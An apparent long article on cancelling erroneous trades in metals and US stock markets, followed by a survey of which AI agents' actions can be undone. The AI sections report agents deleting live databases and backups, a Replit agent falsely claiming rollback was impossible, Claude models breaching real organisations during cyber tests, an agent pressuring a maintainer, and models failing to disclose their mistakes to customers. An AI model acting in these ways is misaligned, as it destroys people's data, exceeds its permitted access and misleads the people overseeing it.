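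The FCA found that the price had risen much faster than it could have with the bands working as designed. But it found that the largest cause of the volatility was the interaction between private deals and trading on the exchange. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) notes that the LME, in its response, pointed out that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. The exchange has since limited daily price moves to 15% from the previous close. On 7 March 2022, that limit would have stopped nickel at about $33,300 a tonne, though short sellers might have kept pushing the price up to the limit on the following days.

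The fine was less than 3% of what Elliott alone said it had lost, and it did not compensate the traders. This is moral hazard by an exchange. The LME's poor controls helped prices to rise, and when it cancelled the resulting trades, people who had followed its rules bore most of the cost.

### Suing a US exchange

A US trader has even less chance of recovering money from an exchange. The leading case is *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2005. In December 2003, Nasdaq halted trading in Corinthian Colleges, a private college operator, after its shares fell suddenly. It let trading resume and only afterwards announced that it was cancelling the trades made during the fall. DL Capital, a trading firm, accused Nasdaq of fraud for not telling the market sooner.

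The court held that Nasdaq had absolute immunity, because cancelling trades is part of the regulatory work that exchanges do under the SEC's supervision. It treated announcing a cancellation as part of the same work and refused to make an exception for fraud claims. One reason for immunity is that exchanges do a job the SEC would otherwise have to do, and traders could not sue the SEC for damages over it. Another is that an officer with 30 minutes to rule on a trade knows that one side will lose money, and without immunity might be tempted to favour whichever side was more likely to sue.

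Immunity does not cover an exchange's ordinary business activities. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), another federal appeals court let an investor sue over Nasdaq advertisements promoting WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. But a trader complaining about a cancellation is almost always challenging a regulatory decision, which immunity does cover. He can appeal within the exchange or take the other party to arbitration. In Britain, he could also claim damages from the exchange if he proved bad faith, whereas DL Capital's claim in the US failed even though it alleged fraud.

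## When can a US stock trade still be cancelled today?

In October 2022, the US stock exchanges gave up most of their power to cancel trades. A trade made in regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., now usually stands. Most of the exceptions involve a failure in the system that keeps prices within limits. Outside regular hours, the exchanges still have their broader power to cancel trades. Several exchanges planned to start trading through the night on 6 December 2026, which would extend that power to more of the day.

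### How price bands replaced cancellation

The limits come from the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which the exchanges and FINRA proposed in April 2011 to replace the circuit breakers of 2010, according to the SEC. Since 2013, a central data processor has averaged each stock's prices over the previous five minutes and published price bands a set percentage above and below that average. If the average is $20 and the percentage is 10%, trading venues must have procedures to stop the stock trading below $18 or above $22. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading, which gives people a few minutes to work out whether the stock's value has changed. The bands should therefore prevent a sale at one cent, so nobody has to decide afterwards who should bear the loss.

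For about nine years, though, the bands and the cancellation rules used different percentages. Suppose a stock was steady at $50 and its bands were at $45 and $55. A sale at $46 was inside the bands, so the exchange's system allowed it. But the price was 8% below the last sale, more than the 5% guideline for a $50 stock, so the exchange could still cancel the trade half an hour later.

After the exchanges proposed the plan, two commenters asked for a presumption that trades inside the bands would stand, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), which sets out Nasdaq's case for its current rule. The exchanges did not change the cancellation rules at the time. A subcommittee advising the SEC made a similar recommendation in 2016. In 2019 the SEC made the bands permanent, and the exchanges stopped doubling their width at the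 open and, for many stocks, near the close. This change addressed an earlier concern that the doubled bands were too wide to replace cancellation.

Nasdaq argued that the bands could be considered better protection than cancellation because they stop a bad trade before it happens. They are clearly better for the dealer with half a trade, but someone who sells at $46 by mistake is worse off than before, because she can no longer ask for the shares back.

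### Errors that last for days

Price limits don't help when everybody in the market makes the same mistake. After U.S. Bancorp made an exchange offer in 2010, some of its depositary shares traded on the NYSE for several days at about a tenth of their real value. The rules didn't cover this, so the NYSE filed an emergency rule to cancel the trades (SEC, 2014).

FINRA's rule still contains a general provision, which the SEC approved in June 2014, for days of trading based on the same mistaken information, such as the terms of a stock split. An officer must void those trades. The usual percentages don't apply, because each trade may be very close in price to the one before it. The officer has until the start of trading on the day after the last mistaken trade to act, or until trading resumes if the exchange has halted the stock. The provision excludes initial public offerings and trades that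 have reached their settlement date.

Faster settlement has since made this power much weaker. Suppose an error begins on a Monday and is noticed on Wednesday evening. In 2014, Monday's trades were not due to settle until Thursday, so an officer could void all three days of trading. Trades now settle after one business day, so Monday's trades settle on Tuesday and Tuesday's on Wednesday, and an officer could cancel only Wednesday's. If the U.S. Bancorp error happened again, an officer could no longer cancel most of the trades by its second or third day.

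At the same time, the SEC approved a provision that if a technical failure stops a trading halt from reaching every venue, an officer must void all trades made between the start of the halt and its official end, whatever their price. The same applies if an exchange lifts a halt by mistake and then reimposes it. The exchanges argued that cancelling these trades would not put the parties in a different position, because the trades should never have happened. That is true of a dealer who bought and sold the stock during the halt, since both trades are void. But a dealer who hedged with options or an index fund could lose the stock trade and still hold the hedge.

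### The rule since October 2022

In 2020 FINRA could still review an off-exchange trade in a listed stock at any time of day if the trade met the thresholds. On 1 September 2022 the SEC approved a much narrower rule for Cboe BZX (formerly BATS), and Nasdaq expected the other exchanges and FINRA to file nearly identical versions. FINRA's version took effect on 1 October. The change made permanent the 2010 amendments, which had been a pilot for 12 years, but limited them mainly to trades outside regular hours.

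The table sets out when FINRA can now cancel a trade made in regular hours.

| What happened | Trades it cancels |
|---|---|
| The stock has no price bands | Those at least 10%, 5% or 3% from the reference price, depending on the stock's price (10% or 30% in a multi-stock event) |
| Price bands were unavailable | Those at least as far from the last sale as the percentage used for the stock's bands |
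| A member's systems let a trade through outside the bands | The same |
| A technical failure let trading continue during a halt | All of them |
| The reference price was clearly wrong after a corporate action, a new listing, or a pause that ended without an auction | Those too far from a corrected reference price |

The stocks without bands include rights and warrants, which let their holders buy shares. For these, an officer can still consider additional factors such as news, as under the 2009 test, unless the event involves five or more securities.

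When the bands fail, FINRA and the exchanges use the bands' percentages instead of the older 10%, 5% and 3%. Otherwise, a trade the bands would have allowed could be cancelled just because a computer failed to publish them. The reference price is still normally the last sale, not the five-minute average the bands use, because calculating that average could take too long for a quick ruling. The bands and the cancellation rule can therefore give different results for the same trade, even though the percentages match.

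The last row of the table covers cases where the bands work correctly but start from a bad price. In one of Nasdaq's examples, a company whose shares closed at $5 replaces every ten shares with one, so each new share should be worth $50. Trading opens at $5 anyway, and the bands are set at $4.50 and $5.50, so the stock can trade only at prices about 90% too low. The exchange would use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

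A poor quote can also distort the bands. Suppose a stock is trading at $20 when a large buy order pushes it to its upper limit of $22 and causes a pause. The buyer withdraws the order. When trading resumes, the only prices left are a bid at $10 and an offer at $90, so the data processor takes the midpoint, $50, and sets the bands at $45 and $55. A trade at $50 would then be inside the bands, even though that is more than twice the stock's price a few minutes earlier. In this case the exchange would judge the trade against $22, the limit that caused the pause.

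Nasdaq's Rule 11890 is similar to FINRA's rule, but its provision for trades outside the bands covers failures of the exchange's technology, while FINRA's covers failures of a member's technology. This is probably because Nasdaq's own computers should reject such trades on the exchange, while off the exchanges the brokerage firm or dark pool handling the order should reject them.

A firm asking FINRA to cancel such a trade must certify that a genuine technical problem caused it. If the firm does, the officer has to cancel the trade. The firm cannot get a trade inside the bands cancelled, however badly its software malfunctioned.

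### Deadlines and appeals

FINRA's 30-minute target and next-day deadline still apply. For trades made during a halt, the 30 minutes start when somebody detects the trades, and the final deadline is the start of regular hours the next day.

A firm that loses from a cancellation can generally appeal within FINRA, unless FINRA made the decision jointly with an exchange. The rule is inconsistent about decisions made when a member's technology causes trades outside the price bands. Its main text bars appeals of these decisions, but its supplementary material allows them. A firm affected by such a decision would need FINRA to clarify which provision applies.

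### Knight's trades under today's rule

If Knight's software failed in the same way today, the price bands would prevent its worst prices, and nearly all its other trades would stand. Wizzard Software opened at about $3.60 on 1 August 2012 and reached $14.76. With 10% bands, the price would have to rise by 10% about 15 times to get that high, probably with several trading pauses, and Knight's staff might find the fault before then.

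But the bands limit how quickly a price can move, not how far. They follow the average of recent trades, so a program that keeps buying can gradually pull them upwards, and every trade it makes is valid. Harley-Davidson fell 12.5% on the morning of Knight's error. A fall of that size could easily happen inside the bands if it were spread over most of an hour, and Knight would have no grounds to cancel any of its sales.

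The NYSE cancelled trades in six securities. Today it could still review the trades in only one of them, the rights to buy shares in the Reaves fund, because rights have no price bands. The rights were among the lowest-priced securities Knight traded, at about five cents or less, but they would be its most valuable remaining claim.

The 2022 rule would make little difference to the bulk of Knight's loss. Most of Knight's trades in 2012 were too close to the market price to be cancelled, and today they would fall inside the price bands.

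### The missing opening auctions of January 2023

The new rule had its first large test on 24 January 2023, less than four months after it took effect. The NYSE normally opens each stock with an auction, which gathers orders and finds a single opening price. That day, the exchange began ordinary trading in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without an auction, according to an exchange statement in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). The cause was a manual error in the configuration of its disaster recovery system.

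Without an opening price from the auction, the system set each stock's bands from its first trade of the day. Nothing limited the price of that first trade. More trades then went through while the NYSE sent the information to the central data processor and waited for the bands. About 84 securities soon moved far enough to trigger trading pauses.

The exchange cancelled trades that happened after 9:30 but before the bands arrived, if their prices differed from the reference price by more than the percentage used for the stock's bands. About 4,341 trades in 251 securities qualified, roughly a fifth as many as the exchanges and FINRA cancelled after the Flash Crash. This time the rule already specified the percentage, so officials didn't have to choose one.

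The result was still odd for some traders. Suppose a stock last sold at $40 and its first trade that morning was at $30. The NYSE cancelled that trade because it was 25% below the last sale. But the trade had already set the price bands, which would be $27 and $33 if they were 10% either side of it. Someone who sold at $31 just after the bands took effect could not get her shares back, even though the trade that set them had been cancelled. The provision for wrong reference prices would not obviously help her, because it covers only corporate actions, new listings and pauses that end without an auction.

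In the 84 securities where trading paused, the NYSE also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant. This removed them from the day's official high and low prices but did not cancel them, so an investor could still be bound by a trade that the exchange considered too unrepresentative to include in its statistics.

The NYSE processed most of the cancellations on the day of the error and planned to finish on Wednesday. At the time, trades took two business days to settle, so it had until Thursday. Trades now settle in one business day, so these would have settled on Wednesday.

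### Trading through the night

Investors have traded US stocks overnight on private trading systems for several years. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) names Blue Ocean, Bruce, Interactive Brokers and OTC Moon, and includes Nasdaq's statement that much of the demand comes from Asia. UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6* cites SEC staff figures reported by Euronews. Overnight trading made up 0.9% of US stock volume in August 2026, but its average daily volume was 359% higher than a year earlier.

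By August 2026 the SEC had approved overnight trading on four exchanges: 24X, NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and Cboe EDGX. None had started, because their rules require a running consolidated tape and the tape did not yet operate at night. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief to 24X National Exchange LLC* (2026) gives 6 December as the date for the tape to begin. If the tape is late, 24X may start without it on 24 January 2027. In the week before the planned launch, National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) still gave 9 p.m. on 6 December as the expected opening time for Nasdaq and NYSE Arca.

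With the new session, the protection a trader has depends on the time of day.

| Eastern time | Price bands | When a trade can be cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | None | At least 20%, 10% or 6% from the reference price, depending on the stock's price |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Moving | Only in the listed cases |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | None | As before 9:30 a.m. |
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Fixed for the night | As before 9:30 a.m. |

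Multi-stock events outside regular hours have the same 10% and 30% thresholds as in the 2010 amendments.

The overnight bands are new and temporary. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock's listing exchange compares the official closing price with the price of the last standard-sized lot sold as of 7:45 p.m. (the National Law Review article gives 7:30). It sets the lower band 20% below the lower price and the upper band 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $40 and its last such sale is at $42, it can trade between $32 and $50.40 all night.

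This brings back, overnight, the conflict that the 2022 rule removed from daytime trading. Suppose the stock last sold at $40 and somebody buys it at $35. The trade is well inside the bands, but the price is 12.5% below the last sale and the overnight threshold for a $40 stock is 10%, so the exchange can cancel it. The risk of cancellation gives a dealer considering a $35 bid at 2 a.m. the same reason to hesitate as a dealer bidding during the Flash Crash.

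There is still a case for keeping cancellation at night, because with so few people trading, one mistaken order can move a price a long way, and fixed bands 20% from the evening's prices leave room for a large loss. But the last sale is a less reliable guide to a stock's value at night. In a stock that hardly trades, it could be hours old by 2 a.m., and the company might have announced bad news since. An officer can take news into account or choose a different reference price, which makes the ruling fairer but harder to predict.

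Cancellation matters most for cheap stocks, because the overnight bands have a minimum width. For a stock that closes at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price. A $10 stock can therefore trade between $7 and $13, and a $2 stock has no lower limit. The bands would not stop a sale of the $2 stock at ten cents, but an officer could cancel it, since any price of $1.60 or less is at least 20% below the last sale.

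Other overnight rules should make such a sale less likely. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca generally accept only limit orders at night, so a stop-loss order can't sell at whatever price is available. The exchanges also halt a stock overnight before certain corporate actions, such as a split or a merger, and reopen it at 8 a.m. That should prevent some errors like the $50 share that opens at $5, at least until more people are awake to notice them.

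Unlike the daytime bands, the overnight bands do not cause automatic pauses, so a stock can stay at its limit. If the limit keeps traders from finding a realistic price, the listing exchange can halt the stock for the rest of the night. In the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges and FINRA accept that the bands may sometimes hold back a justified price change, but expect this to affect only a minority of stocks. They end the bands at 4 a.m. because many companies publish their results in the early morning, when price moves of more than 20% may be justified.

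In a poll the exchange MEMX ran of its members, 74% said price bands should cover all open hours (MEMX, *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading*, 2025). For now, trading in the early morning and evening relies on the cancellation rules and on whatever limits each exchange and broker applies.

FINRA can use its ordinary rule to review overnight trades made off the exchanges, and private venues may have their own policies. CODA Markets' *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy*, for example, uses the same percentages as the exchanges' former pilot rules. FINRA usually follows an exchange's decision on similar trades, but it had none to follow when only private venues operated overnight. Overnight trading on exchanges should make rulings more consistent.

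Nearly continuous trading also makes FINRA's final deadline harder to interpret. In extraordinary circumstances, an officer must act by the start of trading on the day after the trade. This deadline was clear when the market closed every evening, but sessions now run through midnight. On a literal reading, an officer would have only an hour to act on a trade made at 11 p.m. on a Monday, because Tuesday's trading starts at midnight. FINRA may well mean the start of regular hours, the wording it uses for trades made during halts, but this is not specified in its text as of July 2026.

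The exchanges and FINRA plan to study the first months of overnight trading and then propose permanent bands, which will probably move like the daytime ones. They could also decide at that point that overnight trades inside the bands should stand.

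## Which actions of AI agents can be undone?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. Whether anyone can undo an action depends mostly on what it changed and who controls that thing afterwards. A company can restore one of its own files from a saved version. It can ask for a mistaken payment back, though this usually takes time or money. But it can't make a customer forget an email, and it can't delete its data from other people's computers.

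### What is left after a reversal

| Outcome | Example | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | A file with a saved version | Anything that happened while the file was wrong |
| Offset at a cost | A payment that the recipient refunds | Fees, delay and a record of both payments |
| Beyond recall | A message someone has read, data disclosed to an outsider, code run on someone else's machine | What the reader knows, the copies, or whatever the code did |

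The same action can belong in different rows. A deleted file can be restored only if somebody has a recent copy. A regular supplier will probably return a mistaken payment, but a fraudster won't. An agent's owner therefore needs to know where the backups are and whom the agent is dealing with, as well as which tools it has, to tell which mistakes she could reverse.

A refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. It is like buying back shares after a bad sale, while restoring a file is more like cancelling the sale.

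*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the agent's context (the text it is working from) from the outside world. An operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point. Changes to the outside world are harder to undo, and the paper counts an action as reversible only if a second action undoes it exactly. It treats actions that change nothing in the outside world as needing no rollback. That seems too lenient for an action like opening a confidential file, which leaves the file unchanged but puts its contents in the agent's context and perhaps in the logs of the company that runs the model.

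*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, Berkeley, was an early attempt to build undo into agents. It proposed that people check what an agent has done, rather than approve each step beforehand, because results are often easier to judge than code. This is only safe if a bad result does limited harm, so the proposed system would undo actions where it could and otherwise limit the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read email but not send any.

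Patil and colleagues point out that undo also depends on access. Someone with full control of a database can restore it, but an agent using Gmail has only the functions Gmail offers. One workaround is to copy each email before deleting it. Deleting a message sent in the workplace chat program Slack, another of their examples, is a less convincing undo because a colleague may have already read it.

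### How "undo send" works

The "undo send" button in an email program cancels a message before it leaves, rather than retrieving it afterwards. When the user presses "send", the program waits for a short time, usually a matter of seconds, before sending the message. The button disappears once the message has gone.

A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. A person may spot a wrong name in the address line just after pressing send, but an owner who is at lunch while her agent sends 200 messages is much less likely to catch an error in time. An hour's delay would give her a better chance but make the agent too slow for conversation.

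### An invented incident

In an invented incident, an online shop asks its AI agent to find orders that arrived late and pay each customer $20 in compensation. The agent misreads the dates and marks 180 on-time orders as late in the shop's database. It then makes 180 payments and sends 180 emails blaming the courier. It also mistakenly sends a spreadsheet of the customers' names and addresses to another company instead of the courier.

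The owner notices two hours later. She can correct all 180 entries using a copy of the database from that morning. If she restores the whole database, she will lose the 12 orders that have come in since the copy was made and have to enter them again. She asks the customers to return the money, and 60 of them do, which costs the shop $1 each in bank fees. She deletes the ten emails that are still waiting to go out.

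| Action | Number | Reversed or stopped | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entries changed | 180 | 180 | Nothing, if she re-enters any lost orders |
| Payments of $20 | 180 | 60 | A loss of $2,460, including fees |
| Emails blaming the courier | 180 | 10 | 170 delivered emails |
| Spreadsheet sent to the wrong company | 1 | 0 | 180 people's addresses in a stranger's inbox |

The shop has reversed or stopped 250 of the agent's 541 actions, or 46%. That figure is almost meaningless, because the single spreadsheet may do more harm than all the database entries together. The owner can ask the other company to delete the spreadsheet, and it will probably say it has, but she can't check for copies. She can also send the 170 customers a second email saying that the courier was on time, but some of them won't read it.

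### Missing backups

Database deletions should be among the easiest mistakes to reverse, but several real cases went badly because of where the backups were.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 it was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that this deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. One command could delete both because the backups were on the same volume as the data, as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains.

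The most recent surviving backup was three months old. Jer Crane, the founder, spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Rebuilding records this way is slower than restoring a backup, and it recovers only information recorded elsewhere. A booking made by phone and paid in cash would probably have left no such record. With a recent backup on a separate volume, the same deletion might have been a minor problem.

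In a similar accident in July 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

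People can also give up on data that still exists. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a coding-tools company, deleted a live database and reportedly said that rollback was impossible, which was wrong. Anyone who believed it might have started rebuilding the data by hand. A system's owner should test a backup by restoring it, preferably before an accident, rather than rely on what the agent says.

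### Code on other people's machines

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were supposed to attack simulated targets with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026). PyPI's security systems then removed the package, which prevented further downloads but changed nothing on the 15 systems that had already run it.

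One of those systems belonged to a security company. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get into more of its infrastructure. A company in that position can replace its credentials as a compensating action, which makes the stolen ones useless. This doesn't undo access that has already taken place, so the company still has to find out what the intruder saw or changed.

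In another case, which Anthropic considered the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic could delete its copies. Because Anthropic was identifiable and cooperative, the company would have better reason than most victims to believe the data had been deleted, but it would still have to take Anthropic's word for it.

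Recovery also started late. The earliest incident dated back to April, but Anthropic didn't find the incidents until 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Stolen credentials might therefore have gone unreplaced for up to three months because the affected organisation didn't know about the theft.

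Disclosed data can spread much faster than that. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, through a packaging error by the company rather than an action by an agent. Developers had copied roughly 512,000 lines within hours, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026). Deleting the original could not remove those copies.

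Some incidents leave no damaged file to restore. SBS News reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had opened files from Medicare, a public health insurance programme. A backup can't undo that, because the harm depends on who or what has received the contents. A month earlier, Business Standard reported on test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an agent put pressure on a software maintainer, a person who looks after shared code. A maintainer who gives in and accepts a bad change can remove it later, but she has still been pressured, and anyone who has installed the changed version is in much the same position as the owners of the 15 systems.

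### Saved states and staged execution

The simplest technical method is to save a copy of the system before the agent acts and restore it if something goes wrong. But if an operator restores only the files, the agent's context still describes the changes it made, and the agent may carry on as if they were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and its environment together. It also keeps notes from the failed attempt so that the agent may avoid repeating it.

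Restoring a saved state can make matters worse if the agent has already done something outside the system. Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice and then crashes. Its operator restores the state saved just before the payment. That state has no record of the payment, so the agent pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds this problem in several works from that year, and its remedy is to keep a separate record of the actions that have already taken effect outside the system.

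A saved copy is still much better than an attempt to reconstruct the old state. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested both methods on a customer service agent whose instructions a program had rewritten. Restoring a saved copy of the old instructions brought back the agent's original behaviour. When the program had to write an undo without seeing the old instructions, the original behaviour did not return. This is a small result, because the paper tested only three such undos, all closely related, and on different tasks from the saved copy. Neither method could reverse what the changed agent had already done to users.

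Staged execution means preparing an action and holding it until a person or program has checked it. "Undo send" is a very basic version. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a more elaborate one, in which a service checks each proposed action at the last moment, rejects any that are out of date, and sends the rest through an outbox designed to prevent duplicates. Staged execution is the only one of these methods that helps with actions that can't be undone, because it works before anything has happened. Its weakness is the check, since a person who approves 200 messages in a row will probably stop reading them.

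### Chains of compensating actions

When a task involves several organisations, no one can save and restore the whole state. "Sagas" (1987), by the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, addresses a related problem. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes.

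Suppose an agent books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $300, then finds that no hire car is available. It cancels the hotel, then the flight. The hotel refunds the full price, but the airline keeps $50. The saga has worked as designed, but the traveller has still lost $50. Cancelling in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that has opened a customer account and placed an order in it must cancel the order before it deletes the account.

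*POLAR* (2026) describes a system, SagaLLM, that applies this to agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the task, then runs them in reverse order if the task fails. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run. The objection is fair if a language model wrote the compensating actions, because they may contain mistakes, as the original plan did.

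Many actions have no adequate compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests sorting actions in advance into those with full, partial or no compensation, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. It also warns that if two agents are changing the same records, reversing one agent's work may damage the other's. Cancelling a trade creates a similar problem for a dealer who has already resold the shares.

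Research on AI agents has mostly neglected how to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. That count includes work that only corrects the agent's own memory, and the survey found that reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Companies have begun selling tools to undo agents' actions. According to SecurityBrief, Rubrik says its Agent Rewind product can reverse changes to files and databases, which customers can normally back up anyway.

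### Undo and retry in STRATUS

The clearest evidence that undo helps agents comes from STRATUS, a system for repairing faults in cloud computing services. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM. One of its agents detects a fault, another diagnoses it, and a third tries a repair of up to 20 commands. If the repair makes things worse, a fourth agent undoes it.

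STRATUS measures how bad things are with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The three weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS keeps a repair if the score at the end is no higher than at the start. In one example the score begins at 15, rises to 22 during the repair and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another it goes from 15 to 24 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and the score returns to 15. STRATUS records each change and the state before it, so that it can undo the changes in reverse order. It rejects actions that it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

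Chen and colleagues prove that no completed repair can leave the system worse than it was when the fault was found, because either the score did not rise or STRATUS restored the earlier state exactly. But they assume that the restoration is exact, so the proof doesn't establish that undo works in practice. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, especially where a system interacts with the outside world. The guarantee also doesn't cover the period when the score stood at 30, during which customers may have been unable to use the service.

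They tested the value of undo by removing it. All three versions in the table used OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same 13 simulated faults.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

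Retrying without undo fixed only one more fault than making a single attempt, apparently because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next. Thirteen faults is a small sample, but the gap between nine and three is large. In a second set of tests, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults, but in eight problems it relied on the artificial faults disappearing when it restarted the failing component. The authors say this might not work with real faults.

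This field still relies heavily on STRATUS. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud computing research, recommends safety rules that let agents' actions be rolled back, and cites only STRATUS in support. Everything STRATUS was used to repair also belonged to a cloud platform built to return to a recorded state. An agent that emails customers doesn't work on such a platform.

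### When the confirmation gets lost

An agent can't decide whether to undo or repeat an action if it doesn't know whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation. An agent sends a request, such as renewing a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent sees only an error. If it tries again, the customer pays twice.

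They ran each task once normally and once with the confirmation removed, keeping everything else the same. The main study covered 2,880 such pairs across 12 tasks, using two small models from Meta's Llama family. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the agent completed the normal run, it recovered from the missing confirmation only 46.7% of the time.

| Method | Recovered, if the agent could do the task normally | Duplicate effects, all trials |
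|---|---|---|
| Try again | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Label each request so the server can recognise a repeat | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local record of requests | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Agents using labels recovered every time and made no duplicates on the three tasks where the receiving service checked the labels. The other nine services ignored the labels, and on five of the tasks every retry caused a duplicate, with or without a label. The average benefit of labelling was therefore statistically uncertain. Keeping a local record helped little, because it shows what the agent sent but not what the receiving service did with it.

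Despite its name, UndoBench mainly tests whether agents avoid doing the same thing twice. Sah and colleagues list a failure during the compensating action itself as a possible problem, but their experiments do not cover it. For example, if the confirmation of a refund is lost and the agent requests the refund again, the customer receives the money twice.

The agents in the main study were also small by 2026 standards. But commercial models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault, so size probably doesn't fully explain it.

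### Do agents repair their own mistakes?

Unlike a lost confirmation, many mistakes produce no error message. If a customer service agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success because it has carried out the agent's instruction.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that AI models had actually made in simulated tasks. They recreated the situation as it stood right after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there, for a total of 5,760 runs. In some runs, the model got no help. In others, it was told that there had been a mistake, and in some of those it was also told where the mistake was, or both where it was and how to repair it. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the mistake, finished the task, left other protected data alone and, where there was a simulated customer, told the customer what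 had happened.

| Help given | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recoveries, all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Told that there was a mistake | 15% | 2% |
| Told where it was | 16% | 2% |
| Told how to repair it | 27% | 5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 models, although it ran in only two of the three simulated environments. These rates are low partly because some of the mistakes had no remedy. The researchers had demonstrated a working repair for 57 of the 129 mistakes and proved from the software's code that 15 could not be repaired. They didn't know whether the other 57 could be. But even when a repair was known and it had full instructions, GPT-6.1-sol completed only 54% of recoveries in the two environments where it ran. Restoring a deleted record was especially hard. In one environment, models succeeded in only 2 of 60 attempts, although a repair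 existed and they had guidance.

Ordinary tests, which check only whether the agent finished its task, would miss many of these mistakes. In the environment that simulates personal apps, models passed the original task's test in 84 runs, but in 40 of those the mistake was still there, sometimes as a duplicate payment.

The agent might not tell her about the mistake either. In the customer service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the mistake in 74% of runs without repair instructions, and no other model did so in more than 6%. Some models also reintroduced mistakes they had corrected. In one environment, this happened in 13 of the 84 runs where the model had corrected a mistake with the help of instructions.

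Dokme and colleagues score recovery against fixed criteria, but *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that people's preferences for repair varied with the situation. Some owners might want a quick partial fix, while others would rather have the agent stop and explain. The researchers built 50 scenarios in which an agent had to clean up after harm on a computer, and training a scoring model on people's preferences improved the results.

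For 30 of the task attempts, Dokme and colleagues also looked for the moment when repair became impossible. In 14, the mistake was still repairable at the end. In nine, they could identify the exact moment, and it was always the mistaken action itself, so a faster response would have made no difference.

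## Could AI incidents have a cancellation rule of their own?

A cancellation rule could work for many payments by AI agents, because money is easy to return and banks record who sent it to whom. It could partly work for software packages, since a registry can remove a bad one and stop new downloads. It could do very little about a message someone has read, data that has leaked or code that has run.

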